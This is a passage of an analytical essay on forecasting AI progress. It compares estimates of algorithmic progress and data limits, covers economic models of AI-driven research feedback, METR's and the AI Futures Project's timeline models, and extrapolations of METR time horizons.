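*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates how much developers' private methods matter. It finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, but that the amount of compute used had a larger effect at the frontier. Over the period studied, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers reduced the compute needed at the frontier by a factor of only 7.5. The compute needed for modest capabilities fell much more, by up to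 8,000-fold. On this evidence, better methods do more to reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities than to keep one company far ahead. However, the study covers only models without reasoning training, and much of the competition since late 2024 has been in reasoning.

### Gains that depend on scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* both assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption experimentally and found that it fails for the most important innovations.

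They first ran ablations, removing or replacing one component of a model at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. They varied several parts of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, including how it tracks word order and how its parameters are adjusted during training. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for innovations they did not test, they estimated a total gain of less than 100-fold for small models, compared with the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by Ho's 2024 paper.

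The next experiments explained most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. At an easy performance target, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient, and at a harder one 29 times. They extended these curves to the amount of compute that notable models used in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

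352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The total gain of 3,360-fold averages about 2.1-fold a year over the whole period. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the Transformer and Chinchilla, a 2022 finding that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be twentyfold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

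Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue even when nobody invents anything. If a developer uses the same modern Transformer design every year and only increases its compute, its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the gap between the two widens with scale, but does not grow at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend to 2029 may be counting the growth of compute twice, once as compute and again as algorithmic progress.

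However, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from LSTM runs below 10^17 FLOP to models with about a hundred thousand times as much compute, so a small error in the slope would change the result considerably. They also left out post-training and everything after 2023. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year before Ho's review without much growth in training compute, which would be surprising if better algorithms helped only through increases in scale.

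Algorithms may also favour large runs because developers were planning them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers with a fixed supply of compute would look for methods that work well at that size, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The paper also describes an extreme case in the other direction, in which algorithmic quality, A, multiplies training compute, T, but only until A equals T. If T stops growing, capability stalls at T², however many new algorithms researchers invent.

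The truth is probably somewhere between these cases. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests, as a rough possibility, that algorithmic progress would be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. A threefold yearly gain would then fall to about 1.7-fold. If so, a slowdown in chip supply around 2029 would both slow the growth of compute and reduce the return on research.

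Scale dependence also favours large developers in the race to AGI, because they gain more from each new algorithm and can discover which ones work at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Ideas can also look bad at small scale but work well at large scale, so a laboratory that can run only small experiments may discard an excellent one.

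### How much of the progress comes from better data

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At tenfold progress a year, it would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean whatever improvement remains after they account for compute. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of it comes from better training data, which would explain why the designs are so similar. Developers have moved from unsorted web pages to filtered text, and increasingly to text written by other models for training.

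Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took the best-known public training recipe and text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. As in Gundlach's ablations, the separate gains did not fully combine. Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 44, but the 2025 recipe and data together saved only a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year.

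Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was wasted. Much of it made large training runs possible by preventing them from breaking down or running out of memory, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure. Clean data may also matter less at the frontier, because large models can learn from almost any useful text, while small ones have little capacity to spare for poor text. Patel and Han's largest run used 10^19 FLOP, tens of millions of times less than Grok 4, and they tested only fairly easy benchmarks.

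Two other estimates from 2026 try to combine the evidence. Ho's review puts progress at about tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its estimate is higher partly because early reasoning models were worth roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining compute on some benchmarks, which older estimates largely miss. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold a year. It focuses mainly on inference efficiency, the amount of useful work a running model does per unit of compute, which determines how many automated researchers a company could run on its chips.

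| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Evidence | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and co-authors, 2024 | Pretraining to a fixed prediction error | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64, with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training to a fixed capability score | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with an existing capability | Most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted) | 2–200, around a best guess of 20 |
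| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Pretraining at the scale of 2023 | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 | none given |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, including post-training | Judgement from earlier studies | 10 | 2–50 |
| Patel and Han, 2026 | Pretraining of small models | Recipes and text from 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly running a model on a fixed task | Four pooled estimates | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

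Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Forecasting when the first AGI will arrive requires the rate of progress at the frontier, and Scher's figures are too high for that purpose. The lowest figures leave out post-training or the effects of scale. A rate between threefold and tenfold a year seems the most defensible assumption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in a 2025 remark quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

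Even this narrower range leaves large uncertainty. After three years, threefold annual progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 27, and tenfold annual progress cuts it by a factor of 1,000. These reductions differ by a factor of about 37, far more than the factor of four between fast and slower growth in a leading developer's compute by December 2029. After five years, they differ by a factor of about 400.

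### When data would hold progress back

Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, has said that his model assumes data keeps pace with algorithms. Past estimates of algorithmic progress already include the benefits of better data, so this assumption requires developers to keep finding better data about as quickly as before, even after they have used the easiest sources.

Training sets grew very quickly at first, from about 9 billion tokens for GPT-2 in 2019 to more than thirty times as many for GPT-3 a year later. The Chinchilla rule allows a rough projection of how much text future models will need. Under this rule, a developer should enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion, so each should grow with the square root of compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the required text grows about 2.2-fold a year, which is 11-fold in three years and 56-fold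 in five. Developers often train smaller models on much more text than the rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han estimate that they use up to a hundred times as much text per parameter, which means up to ten times as much text in total for the same compute.

The supply of human writing does not grow like this. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, an archive of the web, and there is a limit to how much a selection can improve. Forethought thinks that shortages of good text have already reduced the gains from larger pretraining runs, and would have slowed progress in 2025 if reinforcement learning had not made up for them.

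Synthetic data, which AI models generate for training, is one way around the limit. It clearly helps small models learn from larger ones. A frontier developer has no better model to copy, so it needs examples that are better than its own model's usual output. It can get them, for instance, by having the model generate much longer reasoning and keeping the best results. Forethought observes that purely synthetic data often works less well than synthetic data mixed with some human text. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data and consider its usefulness a crucial open question.

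Reinforcement learning relies less on existing text, but it needs tasks that can be checked automatically, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each task many times, so good tasks can produce a lot of training material, some of it better than any human example. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvement from post-training alone.

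These tasks are expensive to make. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including training tasks. Skill on one kind of task seems to transfer only weakly to others. There is plenty of data on programming but much less on how good researchers choose experiments, and no quick test can score those choices. Forethought considers it plausible that such gaps will delay the automation of AI research. To fill them, companies might have to record researchers' screens or build training tasks for most parts of the researchers' work.

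Data could also become harder to improve once models match the best people. Until then, a developer can raise quality by hiring experts to demonstrate their work, or by having models rebuild software that people have already written. After that, people can't supply better examples, so AI systems have to construct them, which takes time and compute. Training data would also be scarce for new techniques. Models work well with the Transformer because millions of articles and programs discuss or use it. If an AI system invented a replacement, later models would have no comparable material to train on.

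Forethought expects these problems to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating. If every step takes 50% longer, for example, later steps can still be faster than earlier ones. This depends on the proportional delay staying constant. It could just as well grow with each step, and nobody has yet observed AI research beyond human level.

Before 2029, the gaps in data about research matter more than the lack of superhuman examples. AI companies are well placed to fill these gaps because the research happens on their own computers, where they can see what their models get wrong and write new tasks that target those mistakes. They can't do this in most law firms, hospitals or factories. Unless models learn to manage with far fewer examples, a lack of data is therefore likely to delay TED-AI, which must match experts in nearly every field, more than AC or SAR.

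## Models that combine compute, algorithms and research labour

The simplest way to combine compute growth with algorithmic progress is to multiply them. If a developer's training compute grows fivefold a year and its algorithms improve threefold, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year. It will be about 3,400 times as large after three years and 760,000 times as large after five. The table gives the totals for other rates. In the last row, compute quadruples in 2027 and 2028 and then doubles each year.

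| Growth in compute per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute after 3 years | Effective compute after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2× | 1,000× | 100,000× |
| 5× | 3× | 3,400× | 760,000× |
| 5× | 6× | 27,000× | 24 million× |
| 5× | 10× | 125,000× | 313 million× |
| 4×, then 2× | 3× | 860× | 31,000× |

Scores on capability tests rise much more slowly than these totals. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that a model's ECI score rises about 6.5 points with each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. At that rate, if effective compute grew 15-fold a year, scores would rise about 18 points a year, or 53 in three years. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

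Multiplying the two trends also treats them as independent, but a shortage of chips would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test new algorithms.

### Algorithms that depend on experiments

Whitfill and colleagues build this dependence into their forecast of time horizons. They use an equation that economists developed to describe the growth of ideas:

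dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, E is the compute used for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more experiments than the last if β is above zero, and the same number if β is zero.

Algorithmic efficiency, A, grows at the rate k × E^λ / A^β. This rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so a developer that goes from quadrupling its compute each year to doubling it has halved its growth rate.

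Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. At that value, algorithms improve 3.7-fold a year (4^0.95) if experiment compute quadruples every year. If experiment compute slows to doubling every year, the rate falls to 1.9-fold, after an adjustment that probably takes months. If a developer's training and experiment compute both slow from quadrupling to doubling every year, its effective compute will grow about 58-fold in three years. A forecaster who assumed that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate would expect 416-fold growth.

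Whitfill and colleagues then assume that a model's time horizon depends only on effective compute. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, this implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. To check this, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which use nearly the same algorithms. Models trained with ten times the compute had horizons about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was similar in both families, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models.

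Applying the result to OpenAI's September 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, delays the forecast for a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 on the old trend to 2033. At 80% reliability, a one-month horizon is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown begins. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are even longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

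OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, so these dates are probably too late, and Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative. The proportional link between compute and progress doesn't depend on OpenAI's plans, but it assumes that only experiment compute limits algorithmic progress. When human researchers are added to their model, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

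The equation also implies that a lead based only on better algorithms would fade, because the company behind still has the easier ideas left to find. A lead based on compute would last as long as the company kept its larger share of chips. If two companies keep their algorithms secret and one always has twice as much compute as the other, then in steady growth the larger company's algorithms will end up 1.9 times as efficient as its rival's (2^0.95), whichever company had the better algorithms at the start. With twice the training compute as well, the larger company has 3.9 times the effective compute, which puts it six months ahead if both quadruple their compute every year.

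### AI as a source of research labour

So far, AI has played no part in its own improvement. To include it, economists first combine experiment compute and labour into a single measure of research effort:

research effort = E^(1−α) × L^α

L is the amount of research labour and α is labour's share of research effort. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.67 for α at OpenAI. At that value, 10% more labour adds about 6.6% to research effort.

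Now suppose that AI can do all of this labour. The number of AI researchers a company can run equals its inference compute divided by the compute that each one needs. Better algorithms reduce that need, so L rises in proportion to A. If the company's stock of chips is fixed, A is the only thing that changes, and the equation for algorithmic progress becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(αλ − β)

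A rise in algorithmic efficiency speeds up research by supplying more labour (αλ), but slows it down by using up the easier ideas (β). Without any new chips or people, algorithmic progress accelerates if αλ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Much of the disagreement between fast and slow forecasts is about whether αλ exceeds β (the feedback condition).

On the estimates for OpenAI, αλ is only 0.64 times β (0.67 × 0.95), so progress on fixed hardware would slow down instead of becoming the runaway growth known as an intelligence explosion. The feedback loop would still speed up research a great deal, because companies keep buying chips. With AI doing all the research labour, algorithms would eventually grow 2.6 times as fast as compute, in logarithmic terms, so a company that doubled its compute every year would improve its algorithms about sixfold a year. With human researchers,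 the ratio would be 0.95, and the same company would improve its algorithms 1.9-fold a year, but only if it also doubled its staff every year.

With α at 0.67, progress accelerates on fixed hardware only if λ/β, the return on software research, is above about 1.5. The published estimates that Tadepalli collects have central values on both sides of this threshold, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

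If the condition does hold, the company with better algorithms would improve faster than a rival with the same hardware, and its lead would widen instead. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei's argument that because AI systems can help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

### What the feedback condition leaves out

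The derivation above assumes that AI can do every research task, and that many weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds the second assumption implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of that work it does per unit of inference compute. Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do limit the pace of progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks and gets no more research labour in total.

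Tadepalli scores progress in AI capability and in efficiency, with a score above 1 being enough for acceleration. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency score means that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep the process going. In simulations that vary all the inputs, both scores exceed 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, because the simulations draw on noisy data from before AI did much research.

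The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency improves, which published estimates of algorithmic progress disagree about. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* approaches the question through the ECI. It multiplies three quantities:

- the return on research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs
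- the increase in research effort for each ECI point that models gain
- the ECI points that models gain from better algorithms

Progress sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The paper sets the return on research at 1, because algorithms improved about threefold a year while staff and experiment compute also grew about threefold. If the last figure is 6.5, each ECI point must increase research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so progress would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

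Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, research effort would have had to grow about ninefold. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, equivalent to 9% per point. According to the paper, even that figure is very likely too high, and the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

This conclusion depends on uncertain growth rates. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the upper end of the defensible range, and research inputs still triple, the return on research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The engineers' 9% would then be enough. However, research inputs have probably more than tripled each year too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies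 has the figures to settle the matter, so the paper includes a list of statistics for them to publish.

### Whether compute would limit the acceleration

The formula for research effort used above gives labour a generous weight. With α at 0.67, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort about a hundredfold, even if the company can't run any extra experiments. A thousand times as many researchers would surely choose their experiments more carefully, but they would also spend a lot of time waiting for chips to become available.

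The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are. The formula above is the case in which σ equals 1. Whitfill and Wu work out the conditions under which algorithms would improve explosively in each case, assuming fixed hardware and an AI that can fully replace human researchers.

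| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive progress | What the condition means |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β | Returns to research outweigh the rising difficulty of ideas |
| σ equal to 1 | αλ > β | The same, but only labour's share of the returns counts |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve |

In the last case, a constant number of human researchers would already be enough to cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, so in practice a σ below 1 rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

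One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, comes from how AI companies divided their research budgets between chips and people. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by shifting their spending strongly towards compute, the two inputs are substitutes and σ is above 1. The estimate is 2.58.

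Some ideas need to be tested on models close to frontier size, and frontier models keep getting larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts the near-frontier experiments a company can afford, instead of its raw compute. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not shift their spending towards staff. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

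The same data support an explosion in one version and rule it out in the other. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, as the first version assumes, adding the size of the frontier model should have made no difference, but it reversed the result. The data for the second version are worse. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, which implies that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. The exact fraction doesn't affect the estimate, but any change in it over the years does. Their staff figures also include people who do no research.

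Better algorithms might offer a way around the ceiling by reducing the compute needed for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. Both inputs would then grow with A, neither would run short, and the condition would be λ > β whatever the value of σ. In an online discussion of the paper, Whitfill calls this assumption "pretty reasonable" but notes that it fails in the version with frontier experiments. There, better algorithms increase the effective size of the frontier model as much as effective research compute, so the company can run no more experiments than before. The company might avoid this limit by not enlarging its frontier model for a while, though Whitfill had not worked out the consequences.

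The value of σ may matter less for forecasts to 2031 than it seems, because companies will keep adding chips, and fixed hardware is an extreme case.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes another way an acceleration could end. AI may speed up some parts of model training but not others. Suppose two necessary processes each use 50 units of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it to 50.5. However much AI improves that process, overall efficiency can't quite double. Progress therefore speeds up only temporarily, until the other process accounts for most of the compute.

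The acceleration could also be narrow. The feedback loop only requires AI that is good at improving algorithms, and computers can check that work quickly. A company could therefore reach SAR this way and still be some way from TED-AI. However, a very capable research system might discover methods that make models learn faster in every field.

### From brain comparisons to the AI Futures Model

For decades, forecasters have used such calculations to predict when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project traces the approach back to Hans Moravec, who compared the power of computers with the number of operations a human brain performs. In 1988 he predicted AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

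In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. She combined this estimate with forecasts of compute and algorithmic progress to get a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model used Cotra's method to set the compute requirement but also let AI speed up its own development. Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would have to increase for AI to go from automating 20% of them to all of them.

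Epoch AI's GATE model extends the loop to the whole economy. Investment pays for compute, compute automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment. The same loop can operate within a single company, which spends the revenue from its better models on chips.

| Model | How it sets the requirement | How AI speeds up research | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Compute to train a brain-like system | Left out | AGI in 2050 |
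| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | As in Cotra's report | AI takes over research tasks one by one | AGI in 2040 |
| GATE | As in Cotra's report | The same, within a model of the economy | AGI in 2034 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Time horizon on coding tasks | AI automates coding, then research taste | AC in late 2030, with Lifland's settings |
| METR's eight-parameter model, February 2026 | Share of AI research tasks automated | Staff concentrate on the remaining tasks | 99% automation in 2032 |

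Davidson's date now looks too late, mostly because the model's inputs underestimated how fast compute and algorithms would improve. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model with updated figures gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Model extrapolates METR's time horizons instead of using a comparison with the brain. The first of its three stages ends with an Automated Coder. The model extends the time-horizon trend to the length that its forecasters think such a system would need, adjusting for slower growth in compute and staff, help from AI itself, and the possibility that horizons grow faster than exponentially. Better coding lets a company run experiments sooner, but the benefit shrinks as compute for them runs short.

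In the second stage, from AC to SAR, AI systems improve their research taste, so the company learns more from each experiment. The speed of this stage depends on how good their taste is when AC arrives and how quickly it improves afterwards.

In the third stage, AI does all the research. Progress can then accelerate through taste alone if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, which is this model's version of the feedback condition. In some simulations, AI advances within months from SAR to superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best humans at virtually every kind of mental work. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress depends on getting more chips.

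The forecasters adjust the model's output. In December 2025 Lifland moved the median date for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. Lifland's 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. In November 2026 the project moved its dates considerably earlier.

### METR's eight-parameter model

By METR's count, the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and its creators say that many of the values are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, reduces the number to eight. In the notation used above, its main equation is:

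dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × [(L / (1−f))^α × C^(1−α)]^λ

C is compute, L is now human staff only, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Staff work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do 90% of all tasks, each remaining one gets ten times as much human labour as it did when AI could do none. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

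A rough calculation with the midpoints of METR's ranges shows where the date comes from. AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, and raising the share from 50% to 73% takes about 17 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from 37.5% to 99% takes roughly two million times as much. METR starts with compute growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improving fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate stayed constant, AI would reach 99% in 5.7 years, in the autumn of 2031. METR's simulations give a median in 2032.

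The constant-rate calculation includes no speed-up from automation, yet it gives a date close to the full model's. The feedback loop barely changes the date because METR gives labour a share of only 12–35% in research effort, compared with the 67% estimated for OpenAI. A hundredfold increase in labour per task makes research about 2.6 times as fast with the midpoint values, but would make it about 16 times as fast with a share of 67%. METR finds that changing labour's share within its own range hardly moves the date, since compute is growing quickly anyway. A much larger share would matter more, especially after AI has taken over most of the work.

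METR's model is deliberately cautious in several ways. It assumes that AI never automates research completely and that progress on one task can't make up for delays on another, and it leaves out superhuman research taste. It is less cautious in setting the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute to exactly 1, while the AI Futures Model puts it slightly lower. METR argues that this makes little difference, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period modelled.

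Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. But "a wall" includes slower growth in compute and staff from about 2030, combined with no architectural breakthroughs and no new way to turn resources into better models. Many people who expect AGI later expect something like that, so the exception covers much of the disagreement. Kwa also says that the model took about 15 hours to build and write up, and that it probably can't be tested on past data because AI did so little research before 2025.

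### How single parameters move the dates

In METR's model, the date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find (β) and on how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median date moves to 2034. The median moves to 2036 if raising automation from 50% to 73% takes more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute, instead of about 17-fold.

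The AI Futures Model is much more sensitive. METR reports that changing a single parameter could move its forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049. This parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the one before. If it does, horizons grow faster than exponentially and can reach any length by a fixed date.

The AI Futures Project argues for faster-than-exponential growth on the grounds that AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length. By METR's definition, such a system has an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's post objected that AI can be superhuman with a finite horizon. Few programmers spend more than ten years of their lives actually writing software, so an AI that reliably completed ten-year tasks would exceed any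 of them. Chess engines have been far better than people for years but still can't solve infinitely long puzzles.

Another reader replied that some tasks may be beyond humans however long they work, just as some are beyond a field mouse however long it lives. If AI can do those tasks, its time horizon can't be measured in human working time.

The reply explains how a horizon could be infinite, but the forecast date depends on whether the trend steepens before AC arrives, and the reply doesn't show that it will. The AI Futures Project accepts that a forecaster could reasonably keep the exponential trend and require a shorter horizon for AC, and its model can be set this way. The exponential trend delays AC, and the shorter horizon partly offsets that delay. A forecaster who rejects faster-than-exponential growth but still requires a horizon of many years will therefore get a much later date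 than one who changes both.

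## Extending measured capability into the future

A forecaster can also ignore compute, algorithms and staff, and extend the record of what models have been able to do. The record already reflects everything that drove progress, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find. But this method assumes that those causes will keep growing as they did, and compute growth will probably slow after 2028.

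### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to place models as different as GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one scale. No existing test covered that range, so they combined three sets of tasks. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest set has 66 single steps of software work that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. In the hardest set, most experts can make some progress on a problem in eight hours.

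In January, METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
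| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 3–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and few were left. Opus 4.6 appeared to double the previous record within about two months, but the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this could be a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein has also stressed that the measurement is extremely noisy.

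The growth rate depends on where the trend line begins. The horizon doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. A forecaster's choice between 196 and 89 days depends on whether they expect the recent speed to last.

The rate also depends on the tasks. With the old collection, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. With the new one, it was 131 days, mostly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new collection is an improvement but has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

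### When models could do a year's work

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. A 16-hour horizon would have to double about seven times to reach that length. The table counts the time from May 2026. The last column starts from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which would have to double a little over nine times to reach 2,000 hours, and assumes that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon.

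| Doubling time | Start of the trend | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2024 | 1.7 years (early 2028) | 2.3 years (August 2028) |
| 131 days | 2023 | 2.5 years (late 2028) | 3.3 years (September 2029) |
| 196 days | 2019 | 3.7 years (early 2030) | 5.0 years (May 2031) |

Errors in the starting value matter less than the choice of doubling time. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed attempts, small samples and guessed times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates for 50% success by 3.5 to 8 months. If METR gave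 the harder tasks to stronger testers, the doubling time itself could change, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether this had happened.

The slowest rate already looks doubtful. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Cotra decided that her forecasts for software were much too conservative. That single result was weak evidence because its confidence interval was wide. But by May, the lower bound for Mythos Preview was not far below what the long-run trend had implied for December.

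None of the dates in the table is a date for AGI. The tasks come from software and AI research, and a model that can write a year's worth of software may still be poor at legal negotiation. A model also fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. Test tasks come with instructions, while an employee spends much of the year working out what needs doing and learning from what went wrong. Second Thoughts concluded in May 2025 that METR's study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The evidence against those forecasts has since weakened because the doubling time has shortened.

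AGI could also arrive before models reach a 2,000-hour horizon. People usually divide a year's work into pieces that take days or weeks, and check each piece before going on. A model that could divide up projects well might need a horizon of only one working month, or about 167 hours. At the three rates in the table, models would reach that horizon at 50% success between March 2027 and March 2028.

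### Whether progress has accelerated

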